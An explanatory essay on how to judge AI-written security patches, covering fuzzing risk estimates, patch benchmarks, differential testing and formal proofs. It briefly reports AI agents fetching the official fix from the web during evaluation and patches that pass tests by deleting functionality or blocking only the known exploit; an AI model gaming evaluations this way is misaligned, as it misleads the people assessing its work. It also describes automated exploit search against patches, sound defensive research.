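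The bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the fuzzer draws them. Suppose a fuzzer tests the 2016 fix to plexus-utils by putting six random lower-case letters after `../`, followed by `_EVIL/f`. Only one of the roughly 309 million six-letter combinations spells "target", so the fuzzer has a 99.8 percent chance of finding nothing in 600,000 runs. The bound of 5 in a million would then be correct, since the true probability is about 3 in a billion. But an attacker who reads the check, sees that the slash is missing and knows the directory's name needs only one attempt.

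Attackers read patches. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them without human help. These exploits work against people who haven't installed the update, but anyone who studies a patch closely enough to exploit the old flaw may also notice a gap in the new check. Random inputs are even less likely to hit a trigger that the patch's writer hid on purpose.

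The assumption of independent runs is also wrong for a greybox fuzzer, because it bases new inputs on the results of earlier ones. Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, studies the residual risk of a fuzzing campaign, the chance that the next input reveals an error when no earlier input has. Part of his approach comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. If a purely random fuzzer has done 600,000 runs and 60 parts of the code have each been reached by just one input, the chance that the next input reaches new code is roughly 60 ÷ 600,000, or 1 in 10,000.

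In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz argue that the chance of reaching new code is a good upper bound on residual risk. They also found that estimates designed for purely random fuzzing substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given error rises as the fuzzer learns. A maintainer who uses the 3 ÷ n rule with a greybox fuzzer may therefore stop too early. Better estimates help a maintainer decide when to stop, but they only describe what the fuzzer would find next, and an attacker may find other errors.

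### AI patches and the original exploit

The first check on an AI-written patch is whether it stops the known exploit. VulnRepairEval tests only this, using 23 vulnerabilities in Python projects, each with a working exploit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models the vulnerable files, asked them to find and fix the flaw, then ran the exploit on the result. The best model stopped the exploit in 5 of 23 cases, and the average was about 7 percent. In most failed attempts, the model had misidentified where the flaw was. Even the five successful patches may be incomplete, because the benchmark doesn't test whether other inputs still trigger the flaw.

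In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) also ran each project's functional tests. Of 319 AI patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities, 24.8 percent passed everything and 51.4 percent failed on both security and function.

Newer models are much better at stopping a known exploit. In a Northwestern University study of 112 bugs, the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). But that model's patches passed the maintainers' PoC+ tests only about 61 percent of the time.

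### 1Password's study of complex fixes

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of Off-by-1 Labs, the research team of the password-manager company 1Password, looked for incomplete fixes in a set of difficult cases. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they chose six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Developers disclosed all six between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Every official fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

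The team tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, and exploring freely. For each vulnerability, it wrote nine prompts that varied in how much they told the model and how much of that was true. Twenty attempts at each combination of mode and prompt made 540 patches per model for each vulnerability, or 6,480 in total. The team excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. The same problem arose in the Northwestern study, where one agent with web access had fetched the official fix by its fourth action.

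1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results for the other 6,080 patches. TechRadar's *Shock horror* splits the failures into three groups.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
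| Left the vulnerability open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but added another | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added another | 2.2% |

The last three groups make up 53.9 percent of the patches before rounding. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models often focused on the route in the PoC and missed similar code elsewhere.

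More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile, because they blocked the way to the dangerous code without removing it. For example, the vulnerability in Spring AI let outsiders send text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often patched this by altering certain characters in the text before it reached the component. This works like a denylist, so an attacker may be able to write the same command without those characters. A better fix replaces the component with a restricted one that can't run dangerous code.

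According to 1Password's summary in *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, 17 percent of AI patches fixed the flaw robustly. Underhill quotes Keith Hoodlet, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the figure was 17 percent of the clean fixes. The summary is probably right, because 26.0 percent of patches were clean fixes and 37.5 percent of those were fragile, which leaves about 16 percent of all patches.

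### The effect of guidance, and a change in the figures

In August, the press reported that models given correct guidance succeeded 65.0 percent of the time. 1Password's page, as revised in October, gives 31 percent. The page doesn't explain the difference, but other published figures suggest that the two percentages measure different things. HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a Japanese news report, gives rates for clean fixes only. The table shows these rates beside the August figures from Underhill.

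| Guidance in the prompt | "Fix success", August | Clean fixes only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% (1Password) |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% (HeadTopics) |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% (HeadTopics) |

In each row the second figure is about half the first, most likely because the August figures counted every patch that closed the vulnerability, while the later ones exclude patches that broke other behaviour. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* seems to have used the broader count too. It reports an overall success rate of 47 percent, close to the 46.1 percent total for the first two outcomes.

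The revised page gives 15 percent as the success rate with wrong guidance. That matches the broader measure, so the page may be comparing a clean-fix rate of 31 percent with a broader success rate of 15 percent. If so, wrong guidance does more harm than the page suggests, with clean fixes falling from 31 to about 7 percent. The 15 percent may instead cover a wider set of wrong prompts.

An AI system that receives a mistaken explanation of a flaw tends to follow it, even when its own tests contradict it. A maintainer may therefore do better to give the system no explanation than a doubtful one.

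### How far to trust the study

The overall 26.0 percent depends on the researchers' mix of prompts, some of which were deliberately wrong. The 31 percent figure is a better guide to what a careful team would get, though only for complex vulnerabilities. 1Password acknowledges that success varied greatly among the six, and that default tool settings and cost limits may have reduced the models' performance. CyberScoop notes that the study left out stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol.

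The grading is a more serious weakness. The two models being tested also graded the patches, and the team averaged their verdicts. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites sections of the paper, reports that the grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9 percent of the time. For the vulnerability known as Copy Fail, the answer key was the Linux developers' first fix, which contained a new off-by-one error (the program counts one too many or too few). The same error appeared in 248 AI patches, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5 to about 8 percent.

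The critique calls the study disinformation, but this error made the AI patches look better than they were. So did the grading of the Chrome vulnerability, where graders called many patches clean that had only moved the flaw elsewhere in the code. The critique's point that the study has no human baseline is more persuasive. The paper does include two human fixes that researchers could check, the one for Copy Fail and one for freenginx, a web server, and both had defects. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the official fix is not always a reliable standard for grading patches.

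The security company Trail of Bits also reviewed the study and found, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, that some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test. The review also found that 86 percent of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits had an interest in the result because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, an AI patching programme that the 1Password paper criticises. The 86 percent is compatible with 1Password's findings. By the study's own grades, fewer than half of all patches closed every known route without adding a new flaw. The two figures cover different sets of patches, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that checking patches with only the PoC would have accepted many incomplete fixes.

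Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects that FLAWED cites only 19 sources, contains arithmetic errors and describes comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". These faults are a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. The incomplete fixes are easier to verify because 1Password has published all 6,480 patches.

### The cost of a patch and the cost of judging it

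An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. If about one patch in four is clean, a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11. Those figures don't include the work of identifying the clean patches, which 1Password calls "itself a nontrivial task".

In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Mierczuk and colleagues argue that people who understand a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch often understand it well enough to write one. If they are right, checking such a patch saves little or no effort over writing it, and a maintainer who has to reject three AI patches for each good one would do better to write the fix.

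The argument is strongest for accepting a patch, since a single working exploit is enough to reject one. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to rely more on running the code than on reading it, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers.

### Attacking each new patch

P2Patch, the system Iranmanesh and colleagues published in October 2026, produces such exploits automatically. Its exploitation agent and patching agent both receive the source code and a description of the weakness, but not the CVE number, the official fix or access to the web.

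First, the exploitation agent has to write a working exploit for the original program, e₀. If it can't, the system stops, because it would have no way to tell whether a patch worked. The patching agent then changes the program until e₀ fails. Next, the exploitation agent attacks the patched program. It has to find a different exploit that uses the same weakness, perhaps with another encoding or through sibling code. If it succeeds, the system adds the new exploit to the set that the final patch must block:

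Eᵣ₊₁ = Eᵣ ∪ {eᵣ₊₁}

The patching agent revises the patch until both e₀ and the newest exploit fail, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit. At the end the system runs all the collected exploits again and rejects the patch if any of them works. It also checks that the patch hasn't broken behaviour that worked before.

A separate program, rather than either agent, checks whether an exploit or a patch has succeeded. It runs each exploit in a container and records the result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A result is inconclusive if the target program doesn't build or the test times out. The exploit fails in those cases too, so without this category, a patch that broke the program could be counted as a fix.

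In 41 percent of runs on the 101 vulnerabilities, the exploitation agent found a new working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final patches against exploits that neither agent had seen. The official fix blocks only some of these exploits, so a patch could do better than the official one by blocking the rest. The researchers compared the final patches with ones that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote in a single pass from the same description.

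| Unseen exploits | Blocked after a single pass | Blocked after P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Those that the official fix leaves open | 42.1% | 62.5% |

The repeated attacks clearly helped, but even the final patches left open about 15 percent of the routes that the developers had closed. When the exploitation agent finds nothing more, this shows only that its search failed within the limit. A maintainer can't use the 3 ÷ n rule to turn this failure into a probability, because the agent's attempts are not independent draws from a fixed set of inputs. The maintainer can, however, test the agent on patches with known gaps and see how many it finds.

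An agent that reads the patch can still find gaps that a fuzzer would almost never reach. It could notice the missing slash in plexus-utils and immediately try a directory called `target_EVIL`. But the search only works if the vulnerability has an effect that the system can observe in a container. The models may also have memorized some of the older fixes from training, which would make the results better than they would be on new flaws. Two agents built on the same model may miss the same route. In DARPA's competition, the attacks were more independent because exploits from one team could be run against another team's patches.

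## Comparing the patched program's behaviour with a reference

A fuzzer with a sanitizer can find inputs that still crash a patched program, but it can't detect that a patch has deleted the photograph reader's code for camera names. Differential testing can detect the missing code because it runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and treats any unexplained difference in the results as suspect. The old program displays the camera's name for almost any photograph and the patched one doesn't, so comparing them on one photograph is usually enough to reveal the deletion.

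The reference version supplies the expected result for each input, so nobody has to write it by hand. A fuzzer can therefore generate thousands of inputs, and each one tests what the patched program does as well as whether it crashes. Agreement on all of these inputs doesn't prove that the two versions agree on every possible input.

A patched program can differ from the reference without being wrong, just as a secure patch can fail a PoC+ test because its error message is worded differently. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a difference is the strongest evidence of a mistake when the input is valid and the requirements determine the right result.

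### The old program or a correct patch

The tester can compare a patched program with the original, vulnerable program or with a reference patch. The original is always available, but it is a useful guide only on benign inputs, which it handles without a crash or sanitizer error. A good patch should normally leave the program's behaviour on these inputs unchanged. A reference patch also shows what should happen on inputs that crash the original or that it gets wrong without crashing.

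| | Comparison with the old program | Comparison with a reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible for a new vulnerability | Yes | Usually not |
| Useful inputs | Benign ones | All |
| Good patches that look wrong | Those that change benign behaviour on purpose | Those that fix the flaw in another acceptable way |
| Bad patches that look right | Those that keep the old program's silent errors | Those that share a mistake with the reference |

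*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of a patch that deliberately changes behaviour in OpenSC, a smart card library. The library should have freed a file record and stopped when an operation returned a negative error code. A mistaken condition made it free the record when the code was zero instead, then carry on and use the freed memory. The developers corrected the condition, so the library now stops on a negative code, where it used to continue without crashing. A comparison with the old program flags the patch because of this difference, even though the patch is good.

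Reference patches can be wrong too. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the commit that the ARVO collection lists as the fix for a buffer overflow in the graphics library Skia. The commit only changed how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input, so the PoC stopped working but the cause of the overflow remained.

### A patch in the wrong half of mruby

mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language, runs programs in two stages. A compiler translates the Ruby code into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. Both have to follow the same rule for passing arguments to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, or storage slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them all into an array and puts that in a single register. The virtual machine counts the arguments to decide whether to expect an array.

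In some assignments, a keyword argument and the value being assigned take up two places, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. One line of the compiler set this limit correctly, but a later line used 14, so the compiler left exactly 13 ordinary arguments unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 and treated the first argument as the address of an array. If that argument was a plain value, the program read memory it should not have.

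The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead changed the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, by adding a check that the first argument was an array. This stopped the PoC, which assigned a value to part of a string. But a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read, because it goes through a different routine that the agent left unchanged.

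The patch has another fault that doesn't cause a crash. If the first argument really is an array, the agent's check passes, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it were the whole argument list. The program then computes its answer from the wrong arguments. Comparing the patched program with the developers' fix exposes the wrong answer, but comparing it with the old program doesn't, because the old program makes the same mistake on this input.

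### How PatchBench tests patches

The mruby case comes from SEC-bench, which has 300 repair tasks and tests each patch only against the supplied PoC. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3 percent of the tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol. Of its patches, 81 percent changed a function on the crash stack, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed. For 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, but 64 percent of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on it. A patch can be correct without changing the same place as the developers' fix, so these percentages don't show how many patches were wrong.

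To find out, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They started with vulnerabilities from ARVO and kept those whose developers had made the fix off the crash stack. They also compared the functions in progress when the program first reached the place of the fix, F₁, with those in progress at the crash, F₂:

overlap = |F₁ ∩ F₂| ÷ |F₁ ∪ F₂|

The overlap is the number of functions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The team kept only cases with an overlap of one half or less, so an agent can't usually find the cause just by reading the crash report.

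An agent might also remember the historical fix from its training. To prevent this, the team reversed each fix to get the change that creates the vulnerability, then applied that change to the newest version of the project where the vulnerability still worked. They also rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, so the historical patch no longer fits. They prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, removing unrelated changes and discarding tasks where the developers' patch had missed the cause.

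The team fuzzed each vulnerable program for twenty minutes to get test inputs. A directed fuzzer ran for the first ten minutes, following the PoC's route through the code up to some point and then diverging from it. An undirected fuzzer explored more widely for the other ten. The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the undirected one. The team sorted the inputs by running them on the vulnerable program and on the program with the reference patch.

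| Check | Inputs | What the agent's patch must do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Those that crash the vulnerable program but not the reference | Cause no sanitizer error |
| New errors | Those that crash neither | Cause no sanitizer error |
| Output | Those that crash neither | Produce the same final output as the reference |
| Project tests | Tests that the reference passes | Pass them all |

The output might be a decoded value or a generated file. The team ran each reference program three times and discarded inputs whose output varied, since a mismatch on those inputs would not be evidence of a faulty patch.

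### The fall from 97 to 59 percent

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. These included OpenHands, an open-source framework that works with different models, and the top three systems from the AIxCC final (Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck).

| Agent | Stopped the original PoC | Passed the security check | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
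| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
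| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, the success rate is 1.83 times as high when patches are tested only against the original PoC as when they must pass all the checks. About 45 percent of the patches that stopped the PoC failed a later check. This is close to the 42 percent false discovery rate in PVBench, where the patches had also passed the projects' tests.

The comparison and the tests caught more bad patches than the extra crashing inputs did. Codex's patches stopped the PoC in 207 tasks. The crashing inputs showed that 33 of those patches were bad, and the comparison and tests caught another 48. Testing only the PoC would also rank the agents incorrectly. OpenHands stopped far more PoCs with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

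Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent. Most agents had a budget of $5 per task, but raising the limit to $25 increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent, so money was not the main obstacle. The tasks are harder than average because the team chose vulnerabilities whose cause was far from the crash. The share of wrong patches may be lower for ordinary vulnerabilities.

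Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged an array just before it overflowed, but the same malformed data could still overflow other arrays. Other patches damaged the program. Claude Code stopped an overflow in Assimp, which reads 3D models, but changed the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup fixed an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

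Without the output comparison, the average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. To see whether this check rejected good patches, the team read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check. All 18 were wrong. The team also found that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed every check (about 9 of 126) left part of the cause unfixed, as did 6.8 percent of those from Atlantis. Even with a carefully checked reference, some faulty patches still pass, because the fuzzers didn't generate inputs that would have revealed the mistakes.

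### Patches that resemble the historical fix

Before building PatchBench, Shen and colleagues measured how closely AI patches on SEC-bench matched the developers' patches. A simple text comparison would be misleading, because a new comment or error message can make two equivalent changes look different. Their measure, DiffBLEU, ignores comments and the wording of messages and treats added and removed lines separately:

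DiffBLEU = 0.3 × token match + 0.3 × weighted token match + 0.2 × structure match + 0.2 × data-flow match

The two token scores compare short sequences of symbols in the changed lines, and the weighted one gives more importance to programming keywords. The other scores compare the structure of the nearby code and how values move through it. The team counted a patch as likely memorised if it scored above 0.75. In a hand-checked sample, every patch above this threshold was substantially similar to the developers' fix.

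| Model | Model alone, SEC-bench | With an agent, SEC-bench | With an agent, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On average, about 25 percent of the agents' patches on SEC-bench closely matched the historical fix. This similarity doesn't prove memorisation, because there may be only one natural way to fix a bug such as a missing length check. Agents can also explore the whole repository and test their patches, so they may work out the natural fix more often than a model working alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps models recall fixes from training, but they acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data.

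The near-zero rates on PatchBench don't show whether agents rely on memory either, because its tasks are harder and about 40 percent of the patches changed entirely different places from the reference. A better test would be to rewrite the code in SEC-bench tasks that agents had already solved and measure how often they could solve them again. A memorised patch can still be correct, but a system that relies on memory will do worse on new vulnerabilities than its score on old ones suggests.

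### Where to look for a difference

A tester can compare two programs' internal values, their final outputs, or a server's replies. Meta's AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 vulnerabilities, compares internal values. An AI patch and the developers' patch may change different functions, so AutoPatchBench looks for a point in the chain of calls that leads to both changes. It then uses a debugger to compare arguments, local variables and return values there.

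This can reveal a wrong value that never appears in the output. But Shen and colleagues object that it may also reject good patches, because programs can behave identically while holding different values internally. Suppose one patch to the photograph reader finds a length of 100 and refuses the file, while another sets the length to zero before refusing it. The user sees the same error message both times, but the debugger shows 100 in one program and 0 in the other.

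Meta asked security experts to review 44 patches written by Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model. All 44 had passed ten minutes of fuzzing.

| | Experts accepted | Experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values matched | 5 | 7 |
| Internal values differed | 0 | 32 |

The comparison rejected none of the five good patches, but with so few, the true rate of rejecting good patches could be as high as 45 percent, by the same reasoning as for a clean fuzzing run. It detected 32 of the 39 wrong patches, or 82 percent, but 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong. This false discovery rate was high mainly because only 5 of the 44 patches were good.

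The tool also counts the two programs as matching if both time out. In some cases it had nothing to compare, because the PoC never reached the code changed in the developers' fix.

PatchBench compares only final outputs, so harmless internal differences don't cause false alarms. But someone has to change the harness to record those outputs, and the comparison misses errors that don't affect them.

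Web applications often have no usable tests, but their responses are easy to record. *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, by Wang and Meng, presents SlicePatch, which repairs PHP applications. It runs the old and patched applications side by side, sends both the same requests, and compares the status codes and page contents after removing timestamps and random tokens. It also checks for attacks that still work and for errors in the patched code. The old application is the reference, so SlicePatch doesn't need a known correct patch to compare against.

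Wang and Meng tried SlicePatch with seven models on 96 vulnerabilities. Replaying the PoC caught 64.3 percent of the 7,002 failed patch attempts, and the later stage caught the rest.

| How the attempt failed | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The original exploit still worked | 64.3% |
| A variant of the exploit still worked | 8.5% |
| The patch contained a syntax error | 12.3% |
| The application replied differently to benign requests | 14.9% |

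Almost all the failures in the last row came from two older models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. Only one came from GPT-5. GPT-5 still benefited from the later stage as a whole, which sends feedback to the model when a patch fails. Without that stage, GPT-5 repaired 80 vulnerabilities instead of 91.

Comparing replies can give the wrong result when requests change stored data. In two cases, SlicePatch rejected a correct patch because earlier requests had left the two copies of the application with different permissions or database settings. Restoring the database between tests would prevent this, but Wang and Meng decided it would take too long. In another case, a patch with a syntax error broke the login page. The fuzzer spent its whole hour trying to log in and found no attack or error, so SlicePatch accepted the patch. A tester should therefore confirm that the requests reached the changed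 code. Wang and Meng have since made repeated login failures count against a patch.

### When there is no correct patch

PatchBench and AutoPatchBench both need a correct patch for comparison, and a newly found vulnerability doesn't have one. These benchmarks can show which systems write better patches, but a maintainer checking a new patch needs some other reference.

The old program can serve as the reference, but only on benign inputs. Sarker and Lahiri tested this method on 385 patches, all of which stopped the proof-of-concept exploit. Of these, 134 were developers' patches or equivalent to them. The other 251 were wrong patches that the team made by adding small mistakes to the developers' patches, such as reversing a condition or changing a limit by one. One reversed condition made OpenSC refuse every valid name. That patch passed the project's tests, but comparing it with the old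 program on any valid name would reveal the mistake.

| Method | Wrong patches detected | Good patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run benign inputs and look only for failures | 6% | Not given |
| Compare with the old program, using altered copies of the PoC | 10% | 6% |
| Compare with the old program, using inputs that an AI system wrote for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| Have an AI system read both versions without running them | 79% | 19% |

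The choice of inputs matters a lot because random changes to the PoC rarely reach the behaviour that the patch damaged. Even with the better inputs, the method can't establish that a patch is safe to accept. If half the patches it checks are wrong, about 31 percent of those it accepts will be wrong.

DeepDiff compares values written inside the affected function, so it has the same weakness as AutoPatchBench. A renamed variable, for example, can look like a change in behaviour. But the team analysed the false alarms manually and attributed only 29 percent of them to limitations of the comparison. Many good patches do change how the program handles benign inputs. The tool gives the input that produced the difference to the maintainer, who can then decide whether the change makes sense.

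The AI system that only read the code detected the most wrong patches, but this may be partly because the mistakes were artificial. A reversed condition is often easy to notice in a short patch, while a sensible-looking check in the wrong part of the program, as in mruby, may be harder to spot. When Sarker and Lahiri turned the system's claims into benign inputs and ran them, about 65 percent showed a difference, so a maintainer should run the suggested input before rejecting a patch.

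Another substitute is to have several systems write patches independently and compare the results. If two patched programs give different outputs for the same photograph, the maintainer can decide which output is right, or whether both are acceptable. Meta suggests generating several patches and letting a model choose the best, but reports no measurements of how well this works.

Agreement between patches is weaker evidence. No agent solved 67 of the PatchBench tasks, so a vote among all 11 agents could only have chosen a wrong patch for those tasks. Sarker and Lahiri found that patches for the same flaw can still help test one another. When they also ran each patch on inputs written for the others, they detected 71 percent of wrong patches, up from 64 percent, but flagged 30 percent of good patches as wrong, up from 18 percent.

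The expected behaviour can also come from documentation or from the developers' explanation of a change. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a pull request (a proposed code change and its discussion) and turns the stated intention into a test. In one case, developers wanted the Python library Marshmallow to accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. PatchGuru wrote tests requiring the new version to accept these addresses and to treat other addresses as before. It then tried an address beginning with `FILE://` in capitals, which the new version rejected. The old version had rejected it too, so only looking for differences between the versions would have missed the bug.

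PatchGuru gave 39 warnings on 400 pull requests from four Python projects, and 24 of them were right. Seven of those 24 concerned mistakes in documentation rather than code. PatchGuru cost about 7 cents and took 9 minutes per pull request. An earlier tool, Testora, compares the versions before and after a pull request and asks a model whether each difference is intentional. It found 7 genuine problems, and only 32 percent of its warnings were right.

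PatchGuru did much worse in another team's test. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) reports results for 33 pull requests on which PatchGuru ran successfully, 12 of which had introduced regressions. PatchGuru found two of the 12 and raised five false alarms with one model, and found one and raised three with another. The team's own tool, ORION, found two with either model and raised six or seven false alarms. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a maintainer can't treat the lack of a warning as evidence that a patch is sound.

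Both studies looked at ordinary code changes, not security patches. An AI system that writes a patch may also write its description. A test based on that description can then repeat a mistake in the patch, as can a test written by the same system. The expected behaviour should therefore come from documentation written before the patch, or from a maintainer.

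## Proving that a patch is correct

Even when documentation or a maintainer specifies the expected behaviour, a test checks it on only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them.

A machine-checked proof is an argument in a formal language, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. For example, one rule lets you conclude "B" from "A" and "A implies B". A program called a proof checker checks each step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, which help people write such proofs and use a small core called the kernel to check them.

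Finding a proof may take months, but checking it is mechanical and usually quick, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models in *Prediction*. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The maintainer has to trust the checker and understand the statement being proved, but doesn't have to trust or even read the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the patch's author supplies the proof and the checker doesn't have to find it.

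### A proof about one length check

In C, the faulty signed-number patch to the photograph reader might look like this:

```c
signed char len = next_byte(file);
if (len > 64) return ERROR;
memcpy(name, file->pos, len);
```

The specification for the overflow is short: for every file, the program copies at most 64 bytes into `name`. To show that the code meets it, someone has to prove a statement called a proof obligation. Here b is the length byte, signed(b) is its value as a signed number, and size(s) is the length that the copying routine receives:

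for every b from 0 to 255, if signed(b) ≤ 64, then size(signed(b)) ≤ 64

The obligation is false when b is 200, because signed(b) is −56 and the copying routine receives 2⁶⁴ − 56. So no valid proof exists, and an automatic tool can report 200 as a counterexample. If the programmer changes `signed char` to `unsigned char`, the obligation becomes "if b ≤ 64, then b ≤ 64", which any checker accepts at once.

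Most obligations are harder than this. For a loop, the author has to find and prove an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop runs. Much of the human work goes into finding such intermediate statements.

The patch that deletes the camera-name code also meets this specification, since it copies nothing. To reject it, the specification must also require that for every valid photograph, `name` ends up holding the camera's name from the file.

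### Four levels of guarantee

The easiest proofs to get come from the compiler of a memory-safe language such as Rust. Its type checks, together with checks made while the program runs, prevent ordinary code from reading or writing outside a block of memory. A photograph reader in Rust would stop at a bad length instead of overwriting other data. This guarantee assumes that the compiler is right and that code marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the checking, has no mistakes.

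Memory-safe code can still have many other flaws. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes two in Rust cryptography libraries. One library numbered encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. With one common cipher, reusing a number lets an attacker forge messages. In another library, a single malformed message crashed the program.

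Bounded model checking takes more work but can be used on C. The tool turns the program into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether any input violates a chosen property. This check covers all 256 possible values of the length byte, so it would catch the signed-number mistake. To keep the formula finite, the tool follows each loop for only a set number of rounds. If the limit is ten entries of photograph data, it can miss a flaw that needs an eleventh.

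Testers usually check one component at a time, so they also have to make assumptions about what the rest of the program passes to it. *AutoSOUP* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to set up these checks for C components, and tests it on four operating systems for embedded devices. The system documents the bounds and assumptions behind each guarantee. A maintainer can then check whether real callers satisfy them, which was also the question with the missing zero byte in the photograph reader.

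Regression verification compares the old and new versions. If B is the set of inputs that the patch is supposed to treat differently, the tool tries to prove that

for every x outside B, P′(x) = P(x)

Differential testing, such as Sarker and Lahiri's comparison with the vulnerable program, looks for an input on which the two versions behave differently, while regression verification tries to prove that no such input exists. When both versions call the same unchanged function with the same arguments, a regression verification tool can treat the results as equal without examining the function, so a small patch to a large program may need only a small proof.

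The method assumes that the old behaviour outside B was right and that someone has defined B correctly. For the photograph reader, a person still has to decide whether 70-byte camera names belong in B. Many tools also prove only that the versions agree when both finish, so catching a patch that makes the program run forever on some photographs takes a separate check. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses a language model to infer contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees. The paper calls its method sound, meaning that a bad contract may prevent a proof but should never lead to a false one.

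Full functional correctness is the level that takes the most work to prove. The specification gives the right result for every input, and the proof shows that the code always produces it.

| Method | Signed-number patch | Patch that deletes camera names |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | The program stops instead of overrunning memory | Accepted |
| Bounded model checking for memory errors | Rejected | Accepted |
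| Regression verification, with B as all lengths above 64 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Full functional correctness | Rejected | Rejected |

Together, the two methods in the middle rows reject both bad patches, and neither requires a full specification. For a patch to an old C program, using both probably gives the most assurance for the effort.

### What seL4 cost

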